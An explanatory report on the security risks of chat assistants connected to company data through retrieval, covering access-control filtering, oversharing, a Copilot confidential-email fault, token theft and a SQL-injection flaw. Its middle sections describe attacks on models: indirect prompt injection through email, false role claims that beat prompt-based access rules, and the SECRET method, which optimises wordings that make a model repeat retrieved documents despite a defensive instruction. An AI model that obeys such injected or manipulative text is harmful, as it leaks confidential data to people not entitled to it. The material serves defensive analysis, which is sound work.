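# Security risks of giving a general-purpose chat model access to company data without fine-tuning

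## How a chat model is connected to company data without fine-tuning

A general-purpose chat model is a program that continues text, which its maker trains on a very large collection of writing. It contains nothing about a particular company beyond what was public when the maker gathered that collection, so on its own it cannot help with last month's customer emails or the current draft of a contract. Many companies therefore add software that searches their email, documents and databases and passes what it finds to the model along with each question. The combination is a *connected assistant*. The software adds company data and tools but leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training sets, and that determine how it responds) unchanged. Most security questions about such a system concern whose text reaches the model and what the software does with the output.

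Assistants connected to company data are already common office software. Microsoft (2026) told investors on a 29 July call that it had over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its email and office programs. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the call that tens of thousands of customers, including nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, were connecting AI agents to their own business data through Microsoft's products. These figures are Microsoft's own, and some paid seats may go unused. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, compared the 30 million seats with a base of more than 450 million commercial customers, a share of about 7%. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft gave no newer user total on its October earnings call, though Nadella said daily users had risen nearly 50% from the previous quarter.

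### One request from start to finish

Alice is a finance manager. Bob works outside her company and has emailed her to suggest a meeting. Alice's mailbox also contains a message with the revenue of a project that Bob is not supposed to know about. Alice types "Draft a reply to Bob" into her assistant.

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, uses Alice and Bob to study email assistants. Alice is honest and trusts the system. Bob is an attacker who can only send Alice email; he cannot open her mailbox or files. For now, we can assume Bob is honest too, because his email takes the same route either way.

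Before Alice types anything, software splits her emails and the company's documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model. This neural network, separate from the chat model, turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector (or embedding). Passages on related subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores the vectors in a database designed to find vectors close to a given one. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in such systems, call this stage indexing. The next stages are retrieval and generation, and the whole method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

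A common measure of closeness between a request vector $q$ and a passage vector $d$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. For a request at (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, which is a close match, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Unlike keyword search, this method can find passages that don't share the request's words. In an example from Microsoft, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also looks for related words such as "elated" and "amazed".

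The index contains text from everyone who ever wrote to Alice or shared a file with her. In Bhatt and colleagues' design, the software indexes subject lines, message bodies and attachments, so Bob's old emails are stored alongside the finance department's. The similarity score measures only subject matter, so it does not indicate how far to trust the author. Software can apply a check at this stage by leaving material out. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators exclude a site on SharePoint, its document-sharing service, from the organisation-wide index, although they cannot switch the index off.

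When Alice's request arrives, the software embeds it and fetches the *k* closest passages, where *k* is a number the designers choose. In the design that Bhatt and colleagues describe, the search uses Bob's email as well as Alice's request. This is sensible because "Draft a reply to Bob" contains almost no information to search with, but it also means that an outsider has written most of the query.

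At this point the software can check an *access control list* (ACL), which records which users and groups may open a given document. Copilot discards anything the signed-in user could not have opened, and Microsoft stresses that running inside a customer's systems does not give the assistant a company-wide view. The filter is only as good as the lists, and many companies have files that far more people can open than anyone intended (*oversharing*). In Alice's case the lists are correct, but the filter does not protect the revenue figure. The passage gets through because it comes from Alice's own message and the filter checks only whether she may read it, even though the reply is going to Bob. Bhatt and colleagues want the software to check every participant's permissions, including Bob's, before any passage goes to the model.

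A *connector* is software that lets the assistant read from, or act in, another system, such as a customer database or a code repository. Some connectors, including Microsoft's, copy content into the index ahead of time. Others query the outside system when a question comes in. According to OpenAI's *Apps* (2025), a ChatGPT user connects an app by picking it in the settings menu, signing in to the outside service and approving the permissions. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* explains that administrators can also set up some sources for a whole workspace, so that individuals don't have to sign in. It adds that companies can build their own apps with MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into assistants), and warns that ChatGPT may use connected apps even when the user hasn't selected them for the question.

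With the passages in hand, a controlling program, the orchestrator in the vocabulary of Andrew Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, assembles the text that the model will actually process. This text has to fit in the *context window*, the amount a model can read while producing one answer, which is one reason for retrieving a few passages and not pasting in the whole mailbox. For Alice's request the window might hold the following:

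- standing instructions from the assistant's maker and from her company;
- the earlier turns of the conversation, if there are any;
- Alice's request;
- Bob's email;
- the retrieved passages, one of which may give the project's revenue.

Files and links that Alice attaches would go in as well. Microsoft calls tying an answer to such material *grounding*.

Alice wrote only five words of the assembled text. The orchestrator can label the rest to show where each piece came from, and a filter can scan the pieces for suspicious content before they are joined. The model then receives one continuous sequence, in which the labels are just more text. Whether it treats Bob's email as material to answer or as orders to carry out depends on habits from training, not on a rule in the software. This makes *indirect prompt injection* possible, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in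 content the assistant will read. Better reading comprehension would not fully prevent it. Bhatt and colleagues point out that Alice's manager might legitimately send an email asking for exactly the same revenue figure. The two requests could match word for word and differ only in who is asking.

The model then outputs either an answer or a *tool call*, a short structured piece of text that names an operation and its details, such as searching the calendar for Thursday or sending a message to a particular address. The model cannot carry out the operation itself, so ordinary software reads the call and does it. The software can first check the call against a fixed rule or ask Alice to confirm. The result usually goes back into the context window, and the model runs again. A single question can repeat this loop several times. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* advertises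 repeated searches as a way to resolve conflicting details between sources.

The risk of a tool call depends on whether the tool reads or writes data. Some assistants can only fetch data, but others can change records, and the range of actions available to them is growing fast. By July 2026 Microsoft was exposing over 650,000 MCP actions to agents in its Dynamics business software, across sales, finance, supply chain, human resources and customer service. For email, Bhatt and colleagues call an assistant "agentic" if it writes a draft for the user to edit, discard or approve, and "fully agentic" if it sends the draft without the user's involvement, though many people would not call the first kind agentic at all. The user's review is a real check, but it only catches problems the user can recognise, and the paper describes leaks in a reply that looks innocent to the user.

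The model outputs plain text with simple markup, which the chat page then displays as headings, links and pictures. When a page contains a picture, the browser fetches it from whatever address the text gives, without waiting for a click. This sends a request to an outside computer, and the address can carry data with it. Chat pages therefore have a list of permitted image sources, which the browser enforces, and some remove external links before the user sees them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes both measures in Copilot, and ways around them that Ravia's team reported to Microsoft. The display can also help the user check the answer. OpenAI, for example, shows the sources behind each response and the snippets the model drew on. Finally, the exchange is stored. Microsoft keeps it in the Copilot chat history,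 where the user can reread or delete it.

### Where the secrets are

The revenue figure entered the model's context window when Alice asked her question. It was not in the weights beforehand, and it is not there afterwards. In symbols, the model computes a probability for each possible answer,

$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid c),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the contents of the context window. In a connected assistant, company data appears only in $c$. The weights $\theta$ are the same for Alice, for her colleagues and for every other customer using that version of the model.

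Because the company's data is not stored in the model's weights, a thief who copied them would learn nothing about Alice's company. If an administrator withdraws Alice's access to a document, the software can stop supplying it from the next request, without any retraining. An access control list (ACL) can restrict what is retrieved because each document is still separate at that point, with an owner and a list of readers. However, everything in the context $c$ can influence the answer, regardless of who wrote it or who will read the result. Copies of the data also remain in the index and the chat history, and often in logs.

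Policy, rather than the architecture, prevents a model's maker from collecting customers' questions and training its next model on them. Microsoft states that it does not use prompts, responses or data from the index to train foundation models, the general models underneath its products. OpenAI says the same of its business workspaces, but qualifies the statement with "by default".

### Fine-tuning and custom training

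*Fine-tuning* puts the data in the other place. It takes an existing model and continues its training on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own code or its past reports. The software shows the model a piece of text from the dataset $D$, measures with a loss function $L$ how badly the model predicted each next word, and nudges the weights to reduce the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D)$$

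Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step. After many such steps the company has a new set of weights, $\theta'$, and text from $D$ can influence an answer even when nothing from $D$ is in the context window. The model may reproduce some of that text word for word, which is called *memorisation*. The weights do not store separate documents, so they hold no lists of who may read each one. *Custom training* is a looser term that covers both fine-tuning and the much more expensive training of a model largely or wholly on a company's own collection.

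A company might still choose fine-tuning even if retrieval keeps documents separate and permissions intact. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively and cuts running costs because each request needs less supporting text. They see retrieval as a complement to a tuned model but a poor replacement for one. Their employer sells a fine-tuning service, Copilot Tuning, which uses the method in their paper. Their claim about specialist knowledge also rests on a single cited case study, from agriculture. The cost argument is easier to accept, at least for a task that a company repeats thousands of times with the same background material.

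Real systems often combine fine-tuning with retrieval. A company may fine-tune a model on its house style and internal vocabulary, then use retrieval to supply this week's figures. Model makers also do some tuning. For example, OpenAI trained the version of GPT-5 behind its company knowledge feature to search across several sources. That training changed the weights, but searching is a general skill, and teaching it does not require any customer's documents. "Unchanged weights" therefore means that the company using the assistant has not altered them.

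### Four attackers

Bodea and colleagues sort attacks by technique into eight kinds, from jailbreaks (prompts that get past a system's safety filters) to attempts to reconstruct stored data. Starting with the attacker's position is more useful for a company deciding what to protect, because that position determines which safeguard has to stop the attack.

The first attacker is an outsider who can send content, such as a malicious Bob. He has no account and cannot query the assistant, but he controls the text of an email it reads. Anyone who can supply a shared document or support ticket that the assistant reads is in the same position. Restricting the assistant to employees does not stop Bob, because his text arrives through the mailbox. The attack works when the safeguard separating material the model should work on from instructions it should follow fails.

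A curious or hostile user has an account and controls the questions. This user is often an employee, and sometimes a customer using a company's public chatbot. ACLs and the retrieval filter have to keep the user from reaching data they aren't allowed to see. Bhatt and colleagues note that confidential material can also surface in routine work, when someone who means no harm asks an ordinary question. An employee can also attack a colleague by hiding instructions in a document they both edit. When the colleague asks the assistant to revise the document, the assistant can add material from the colleague's private files, which the attacker can then read.

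An attacker may also break into a supplier that hosts the model, runs a connector or stores the logs. The attacker then does not need to fool the model, because they control stored copies of company data or the credentials the connector uses to sign in to the company's systems. A credential that serves a whole workspace presumably gives access to more than one employee's login would. The damage depends on the limits the company set, before the break-in, on what the supplier could reach and how long it kept the data.

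The last attacker can alter training data. Bodea and colleagues describe backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training that lie dormant until a particular input activates them. To plant one in a connected assistant, this attacker has to reach the model maker's training data, and the company using the model can do little except choose its maker carefully. If the company fine-tunes the model, a tampered file in its own training set is enough. The review classes both corrupted training sets and corrupted document stores as data poisoning, but a document store is much easier to clean up, because the company can delete a bad document from the store and its index. A bad training example has already changed the model's weights, and the dependable remedy is to go back to an earlier version and train again without it.

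## Employees and customers seeing documents they should not

Someone with an ordinary account can end up reading a document they shouldn't see for three reasons. The permissions may be too generous, so the person could always open the document but would never otherwise have come across it. A permission check may fail, so the software supplies a document that the company's rules bar the person from seeing. Or the person may ask questions designed to copy as much of the document store as possible. These problems can look the same on screen, but fixing one does little to fix the others.

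### Files that anyone could open and nobody could find

Carol works in marketing at Alice's company. Two years ago, someone in human resources saved a spreadsheet of salaries on an internal site that every employee can open. The file's name is a string of initials, and Carol doesn't know it exists. She asks her chat assistant how pay works at her grade. The software searches everything her account can open and passes the spreadsheet rows that closely match her question to the model, which includes her colleagues' salaries in its answer.

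Every safeguard worked as designed. The access control list allowed Carol to open the file, so the retrieval filter let it through. The mistake was sharing the file too widely, which had no visible effect until Carol had a tool that could find it.

Until then, obscurity had protected the spreadsheet. To find it by browsing, Carol would have had to know the site and guess what the initials meant. A keyword search would have needed the right words, and Carol would have typed "pay" and "grade", while the columns are labelled "gross" and "band". The assistant searches by meaning, so she needs neither the location nor the exact words. It also searches when she isn't looking for a file, and it puts the contents straight into the answer, so she never decides whether to open anything.

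If $n$ people can open a file and each has a chance $p$ of coming across it in a year, the expected number of readers a year is $np$. Suppose that 5,000 employees can open the spreadsheet and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. On average, one person will read it every two years, and the company may never notice the problem. If one employee in a hundred asks the assistant about pay each year and it answers from the spreadsheet, the average rises to 50 readers a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how exposure can grow a hundredfold without any change in permissions.

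In November 2024, the press reported that employees at some Copilot customers had used it to read human-resources files. The most likely explanation is that the files had been shared too widely, since Copilot searches with the user's own permissions. The reports are two years old, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is now, but oversharing doesn't depend on a bug that Microsoft could have patched since.

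In their review, Bodea and colleagues found much less research on the exposure of confidential files to unauthorised staff than on leaks of personal data to a system's users. Most of the remedies they found address leaks of personal data, for example by removing names and addresses from documents before indexing. Yet they note that employees in many organisations may have unrestricted access to everything stored.

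### Where the permission check sits

An assistant that searches with the user's own permissions, as Carol's does, adds no new access but inherits every mistake in the access lists.

Another design uses a *service account*, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. The account can read everything in the connected system, and the software then filters the results according to who asked. This is easier to build because the software signs in once instead of separately for each user.

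Filtering after the search can leave the assistant with few or no passages to use. If the search fetches the ten closest passages, Carol can open 5% of the store, and those passages are typical of the rest, then on average only half a passage per search remains. Fetching more passages helps but is slower. The software can instead filter first, comparing the question only with passages Carol may open, but then the index needs an up-to-date copy of every document's permissions. If an administrator withdraws Carol's access on Monday and the index doesn't copy permissions until Friday night, the assistant can keep quoting the document to her until then. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, also warn that simple filtering by clearance level can cause performance and privacy problems.

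The bigger difference is what a bug can expose. If the search has a bug while using Carol's own login, the document system still blocks files she can't open. If the filter behind a service account has a bug, it could expose any document in the store to her, because there is no second check. In practice the two designs overlap, because an index built ahead of time contains everyone's documents, and an assistant such as Copilot has to use its own filter to apply the user's permissions.

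A public chatbot can be simpler still, with one store of documents that every customer can access. That store should contain only documents fit for every customer to read.

The remaining option is to put the retrieved documents and the access rules into the context window, tell the model who is asking, and rely on it to withhold whatever that person is not allowed to see. This is attractive because it needs almost no engineering and the rules can be in plain English. However, the model receives confidential information before there is any check on whether the person may have it.

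### The confidential-email fault of early 2026

Checks in ordinary software fail too. Companies can attach a *sensitivity label*, such as "confidential", to an email or a file, and write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops software from using or sending labelled material. Microsoft's customers can use such a policy to block Copilot from using labelled emails, but in January 2026 Copilot Chat was summarising some of these emails despite the policy.

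Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February (CW1226324). In it, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders appear to have been unaffected. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January. According to Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and did not disclose how many organisations were affected. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for NHS workers in England. Ada Derana, a Sri Lankan news outlet, reported that the NHS had told BBC News that the contents of the emails would stay with their authors and that the fault had not exposed patient information.

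In a statement to ITPro for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the emails were ones the user had written, so an employee could not use the bug to read a colleague's drafts. But the bug let Copilot process emails it was supposed to exclude, which matters to a company that has labelled its legal advice specifically to keep it out of an AI system. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with its own advisory, since the policy was meant to keep labelled emails out of Copilot and failed to do so.

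Microsoft could correct the fault for every customer after tracing it to a piece of code, but there is no such code to correct when a model enforces rules by reading them.

### Asking the model to enforce the rules

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models enforce access rules when answering questions about a database. The model received a question in English, a description of the database and the user's permissions. It had to write a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, or refuse if the answer required data the user was not allowed to see. The researchers took 233 databases from two existing test collections, Spider and BIRD, and gave each four roles. One role could read everything, another only some tables, and another all the tables but only some columns. The last had minimal access, like a new starter or an outsider.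 This produced about 55,000 test questions.

They scored refusals with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's refusals that were justified, and recall $R$, the share of forbidden requests that the model refused.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that refuses everyone has perfect recall but poor precision, so it can't get a perfect F1 score. The researchers compared a one-step method, in which one model decides whether to allow access and writes the query, with a two-step method. In the two-step method, one model writes the query without seeing the permissions, and a separate model call checks the query against them. The table gives the F1 scores for prompts without worked examples.

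| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B distilled version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The separate check helped every model, but recall is more informative than F1 for security. In a single step on Spider, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 0.708, so it allowed 29% of the requests it should have refused. With the separate check, it still allowed 14%. On BIRD, the separate check reduced this to 5%, but nearly a quarter of the refusals then went to people who were entitled to an answer. Real companies tend to have long policies, and these made the results worse. On BIRD, GPT-4o mini's F1 with the separate check fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

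To find out which requests were forbidden, Klisura and colleagues wrote a small program that compares the tables and columns a query needs with the ones the role may read. That program gets every case right by construction. For decades, databases have made the same comparison before running a query, so for structured data it is hard to see why anyone would give this job to a model. The researchers come close to this conclusion when they recommend combining the model with external checks. They also caution that the roles in their experiment were fixed and clear, while real access rules are often incomplete or ambiguous.

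Documents are harder, because one report can contain some paragraphs that Carol may read and others that she may not. OrgAccess, an earlier benchmark, tests models on the permissions of an invented organisation. Klisura and colleagues report that even GPT-4.1, a strong model when the benchmark appeared, struggled to follow several interacting rules in this test.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models of similar size on about 16,000 documents from a medical dataset, with four roles, such as doctor and accountant, and four levels of access for each role. The researchers placed restricted material in the context window and counted how often the answer disclosed something beyond the user's level. With no access rules, both models leaked in about 97% of cases. With the rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), Llama 3.1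 8B leaked in 9.0% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 42.2%. Because the same rules can leave such different leak rates, a company would not know how well they work on its own model without testing it.

Those figures describe users who ask honestly. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also covers users who lie. Its 11,000 questions covered five departments, including finance and legal. With the rules in the prompt, words restricted to another department appeared in ordinary answers at a rate of 2 to 3%. When the user falsely claimed a more privileged role, the attack succeeded in 28% of attempts on two of the models and 31% on the third. Without rules the rate was about 90%. The rules clearly help, but they fail too often against users who lie to count as access control in the usual sense.

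Both groups propose a better method, which adjusts the model's internal activity according to the user's role without changing its original weights. In Sun and colleagues' test, the better version of this method cut leakage to between 0 and 2.5%. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet doesn't have. Sun and colleagues also present it as a supplement to existing access control.

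These models are mostly small and well behind those in current office products, so a newer model would probably score higher. Even a 1% failure rate, though, would mean 100 disclosures at a company whose staff make 10,000 restricted requests a year. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) adds that a model with a high score on ordinary database tests may still break the access rules often, or reject questions that it could have answered from permitted data.

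### Copying the store on purpose

An attacker who wants to copy a document store through its assistant has to keep making the search return passages they haven't seen, because it returns only a few at a time. They also have to get the model to repeat those passages exactly, though it normally answers in its own words and may refuse to recite a private record. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) present SECRET, a system they built to automate both steps. They assume the attacker can only type questions and read answers, can't add documents, and doesn't know which model is running or what the store contains.

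To reach new documents, SECRET first puts a random passage of ordinary text, such as one from Wikipedia, into the question. The search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to that text's vector. When a document comes back, a small language model blends its content with details from an unrelated text to make the next search text. The new text's vector is close to the document's but not identical, so the search tends to return similar documents. When SECRET stops finding new documents this way, it goes back to random text.

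An attacker can use one language model to propose different wordings of an instruction to repeat the documents. A scoring step rates the replies, and the process repeats to improve the best attempts. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, this took fewer than 16 questions on average. A wording that worked on a strongly guarded model often worked on the others too.

He and colleagues filled one store with 1,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and another with 1,000 entries from a medical dataset. Each question retrieved ten documents, so a perfect attack would need 100 questions, and they allowed 300. They counted a document as extracted if changing at most about a tenth of the characters would turn the copy into the original. The table shows the share of the medical store that the attacks recovered. The "defensive instruction" is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to disclose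 the documents.

| Model | Best earlier attack, no defensive instruction | SECRET, no defensive instruction | Best earlier attack, with instruction | SECRET, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.1% | 36.5% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 49.1% | 16.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.2% | 48.3% | 0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 48.7% | 17.8% | 49.4% |

The defensive instruction stopped most of the older attacks but had almost no effect on SECRET. According to the paper's abstract, other attacks extracted nothing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this is true only with the instruction in place. The extracted text came from the store, not the models' weights, since the same attack recovered nothing from the same models without a store.

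A further test on GPT-4o mini separated the effects of the attack's two parts, the optimised wording and the neighbourhood search. The model refused every plain request to repeat the text. The optimised wording with random searches recovered 32.5% of the store, and adding the neighbourhood search raised this to 54.2%. Most of the danger therefore comes from getting the model to repeat the text it retrieves.

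The severity of this attack depends on whose documents are in the store. The test had no access control, so the model could draw on any document to answer any question. If the software filters by permission before it searches, Carol can use SECRET to copy only files she could already open. That could still be useful to someone about to join a competitor, but she could perhaps have downloaded the files directly. The attack is much more serious for a shared store with no individual permissions, such as the one behind a customer chatbot.

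Documents have also leaked from deployed systems called custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people build by adding instructions and uploading files. He et al. cite work by Qi et al., who extracted stored text from 25 custom GPTs with at most two questions each. They also cite a study called GPTs-Filtor, which found that 618 of 1,331 custom GPTs leaked files. The 3,645 exposed files included a bank's internal audit records. There are few confirmed cases of criminals extracting a company's data this way, which He et al. suggest is partly because organisations rarely publish the prompts behind a leak.

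The percentages also somewhat overstate how well the attack would work on a larger store. At ten documents per question, 300 questions can return at most 3,000 documents, which is three times the size of the test store but only 0.3% of a store of a million. An attacker who wants everything about one project would do better than this suggests, because the neighbourhood search is good at finding related documents. Newer models have since replaced the four tested, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's products.

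### Finding out whether a document is there

*Membership inference* reveals only whether the store contains a document that the attacker already has or roughly knows. This can still do damage, because a person whose file is in a clinic's store is probably a patient. Similarly, employees who learn that their company's store contains a draft purchase agreement naming a rival can guess what the board is planning.

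Methods for finding out whether an assistant has access to a particular document have become harder to detect. According to He and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues began this line of work by showing that asking the model can be enough. Li and colleagues instead compare the system's output with the document, since a close resemblance suggests that the search found it. Naseh and colleagues ask questions that look much like ordinary use but that the system could answer well only if it had the document. A company can use the same techniques to check whether someone else's assistant has its documents.

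Unlike SECRET, membership inference can't uncover a document the attacker has never heard of. Filtering by permission before the search should also prevent it for files the user can't open, because those files then can't influence the answer. Filtering after the search is less safe. If a question about the purchase agreement retrieves ten passages and the filter removes them all, the lack of an answer could hint that the agreement is among the company's files.

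### What each remedy leaves open

Permission clean-up means finding files and sites that too many people can open and restricting who has access. It is the only real fix for oversharing, but it is slow because someone has to decide who should read each file, and employees make new sharing mistakes every day. Excluding the worst sites from the assistant's index helps in the meantime, although anyone who has the link can still open the files. An easy way to test for oversharing is to sign in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and acquisitions.

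Filtering before retrieval prevents most of the remaining cases if the index's copy of the permissions is current. It doesn't help when a file's permissions are wrong, and it doesn't account for who will receive the answer, which is why Bhatt and colleagues want software to check every participant. In their review, Bodea and colleagues scored remedies from 0 to 1. Access control got 0.65 for relevance, which reflects how prominently the papers treat it, but 0.17 for maturity. The maturity score measures the research literature, not commercial software, where access control is long established. It suggests that there is little published evidence on how well permission filters work inside these assistants. They also found no work on how removing personal details from documents could back up access control when a filter fails.

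Sensitivity labels let a company keep a file away from the assistant even when the user may open it. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have also inherited the highest label found in the data used. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, asked Copilot to turn a highly confidential conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report, and the report automatically received the same label. He points out that this classifies the output, and that keeping Copilot away from the source material still requires a data loss prevention (DLP) policy. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that when a policy blocks Copilot from using some content, the error message can now include a link to the company's own compliance guidance.

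Labels protect only the files they are applied to, and Carol's salary spreadsheet probably has no label. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans to add a control to Purview, its data-protection product. It would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, one of Microsoft's assistants, if the system had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimated in December that the control would arrive in January 2027. It will depend on that classification being right, and even a correct label doesn't help if the software ignores it, as happened in the confidential-email fault.

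Query limits slow extraction. At 20 questions a day, SECRET's 300 questions would take 15 days, and an employee working a month's notice could wait that long. A customer could open several accounts. The limit also has to be low to protect a small document store. Even with the defensive instruction, SECRET had recovered between 19% and 30% of the medical records after 100 questions. Watching for suspicious conversations may not help much, since He and colleagues ran two standard detectors over the full exchanges and neither flagged anything. A third, designed to catch prompt injection, caught the wordings aimed at two of the four models. It also flagged 96.1% of a set of complex but harmless prompts, too many for any company to leave it switched on.

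They also tried rewriting the retrieved documents before the model saw them, so that it couldn't repeat the original text. Rephrasing reduced SECRET's extraction rate from 45.5% to 36.7%, but the extracted text kept almost all of the original meaning. Summarising eliminated exact copying, but much of the private content survived in the summaries. When another model compared the assistant's answers to normal questions with and without summarising, the answers based on summaries won less than 20% of the time.

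## Data held by suppliers, connectors and chat logs

Permission checks, sensitivity labels and query limits apply when someone asks the assistant a question. An attacker who breaks into the systems that store the data can read it without using the assistant.

### What a connected assistant leaves behind

Once the assistant has drafted Alice's reply to Bob, the revenue figure exists in several places besides her mailbox, including the search index. The index normally stores each passage's text alongside its vector, because the software has to give the model text. A database administrator or an intruder who opens the index directly can read everyone's passages, because the permission filter doesn't apply there. The passages stay until the company deletes them or updates the index. In their survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues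 (2026) warn that the vectors themselves can also leak sensitive information.

The model's supplier also received Alice's question and the figure, and suppliers commonly keep such data in a log for about a month. A few of the supplier's staff may be able to read it. The log contains only employees' questions and what the search found, but these are likely to cover the subjects that matter most to the company that month.

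The chat history usually lasts longer, often until someone deletes it. Alice can read hers, and administrators may be able to read everyone's. A stolen history can reveal plans that no finished document contains, because people ask about takeovers or redundancies while they are still considering them.

Connectors store credentials for other systems. When Alice connects her mailbox, the mail service issues an *access token*, a string of characters that the connector presents instead of her password. Access tokens often expire within hours, but a *refresh token* lets the connector get new ones without asking Alice again. A thief with both can keep reading her mail without her password or the login code on her phone until someone revokes the tokens. If the connector uses a service account, one stolen token may give access to a whole company's records.

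### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

According to the *Trust Center* of Clari/Salesloft, the company behind Drift, an intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, then later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. Salesloft's later summary mentions stolen GitHub access tokens but does not explain where they came from.

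*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant, reports that the thieves used the Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services, which the investigators think were the main target. Support tickets are a good place to find these credentials because people sometimes paste a password into a request for help. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

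The thieves had valid tokens, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or trick Drift's chatbot. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Salesloft later told customers to treat every Drift connection as potentially compromised. Customers who had connected other services with their own API keys, which work like passwords for software, had to cancel the keys themselves.

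### The flaw in McKinsey's assistant

Lilli is an internal assistant that the consultancy McKinsey built to search its own research and answer questions about it. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security company CodeWall describes pointing an automated hacking agent at Lilli on 28 February 2026. The agent found 22 web entry points that didn't require a login. One of them saved users' searches to a database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of data fields straight into a database command. This let outsiders add their own commands through SQL injection, a type of flaw far older than chat models.

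CodeWall claims that within two hours its agent could read and change the entire production database. It reports finding:

- 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, about 800 for every user account;
- 3.68 million passages from the document index;
- 728,000 files, or at least their names;
- Lilli's standing instructions, which an intruder could have rewritten for every employee.

McKinsey has confirmed much less than CodeWall claimed. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey acknowledged a vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention CodeWall's numbers or the claim about rewriting instructions. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey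 rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said the files were stored separately and were "never at risk".

CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from a dramatic account. But its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had read and amended the post before publication, which makes a wholly invented figure less likely. The two accounts may also be compatible, because an agent can show that it has access to millions of messages by counting them, without opening the ones about clients.

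### What the suppliers promise

OpenAI's promise not to train on business data by default also covers its API, the interface that customers' own software uses to call a model. Anthropic makes a similar promise about data it retains in *API and data retention*. Google says it doesn't train its general models on business customers' data by default either.

A supplier that promises not to train on a company's data still holds copies of it. The table gives standard retention periods from OpenAI's published terms and guidance and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Both companies keep data for longer where the law requires it.

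| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers sent through the API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features also save conversations, for 30 days or until deletion | Up to 30 days |
| Chats in the business apps | Until deletion by default; ChatGPT Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more | Until deletion, then up to 30 days in back-end storage |
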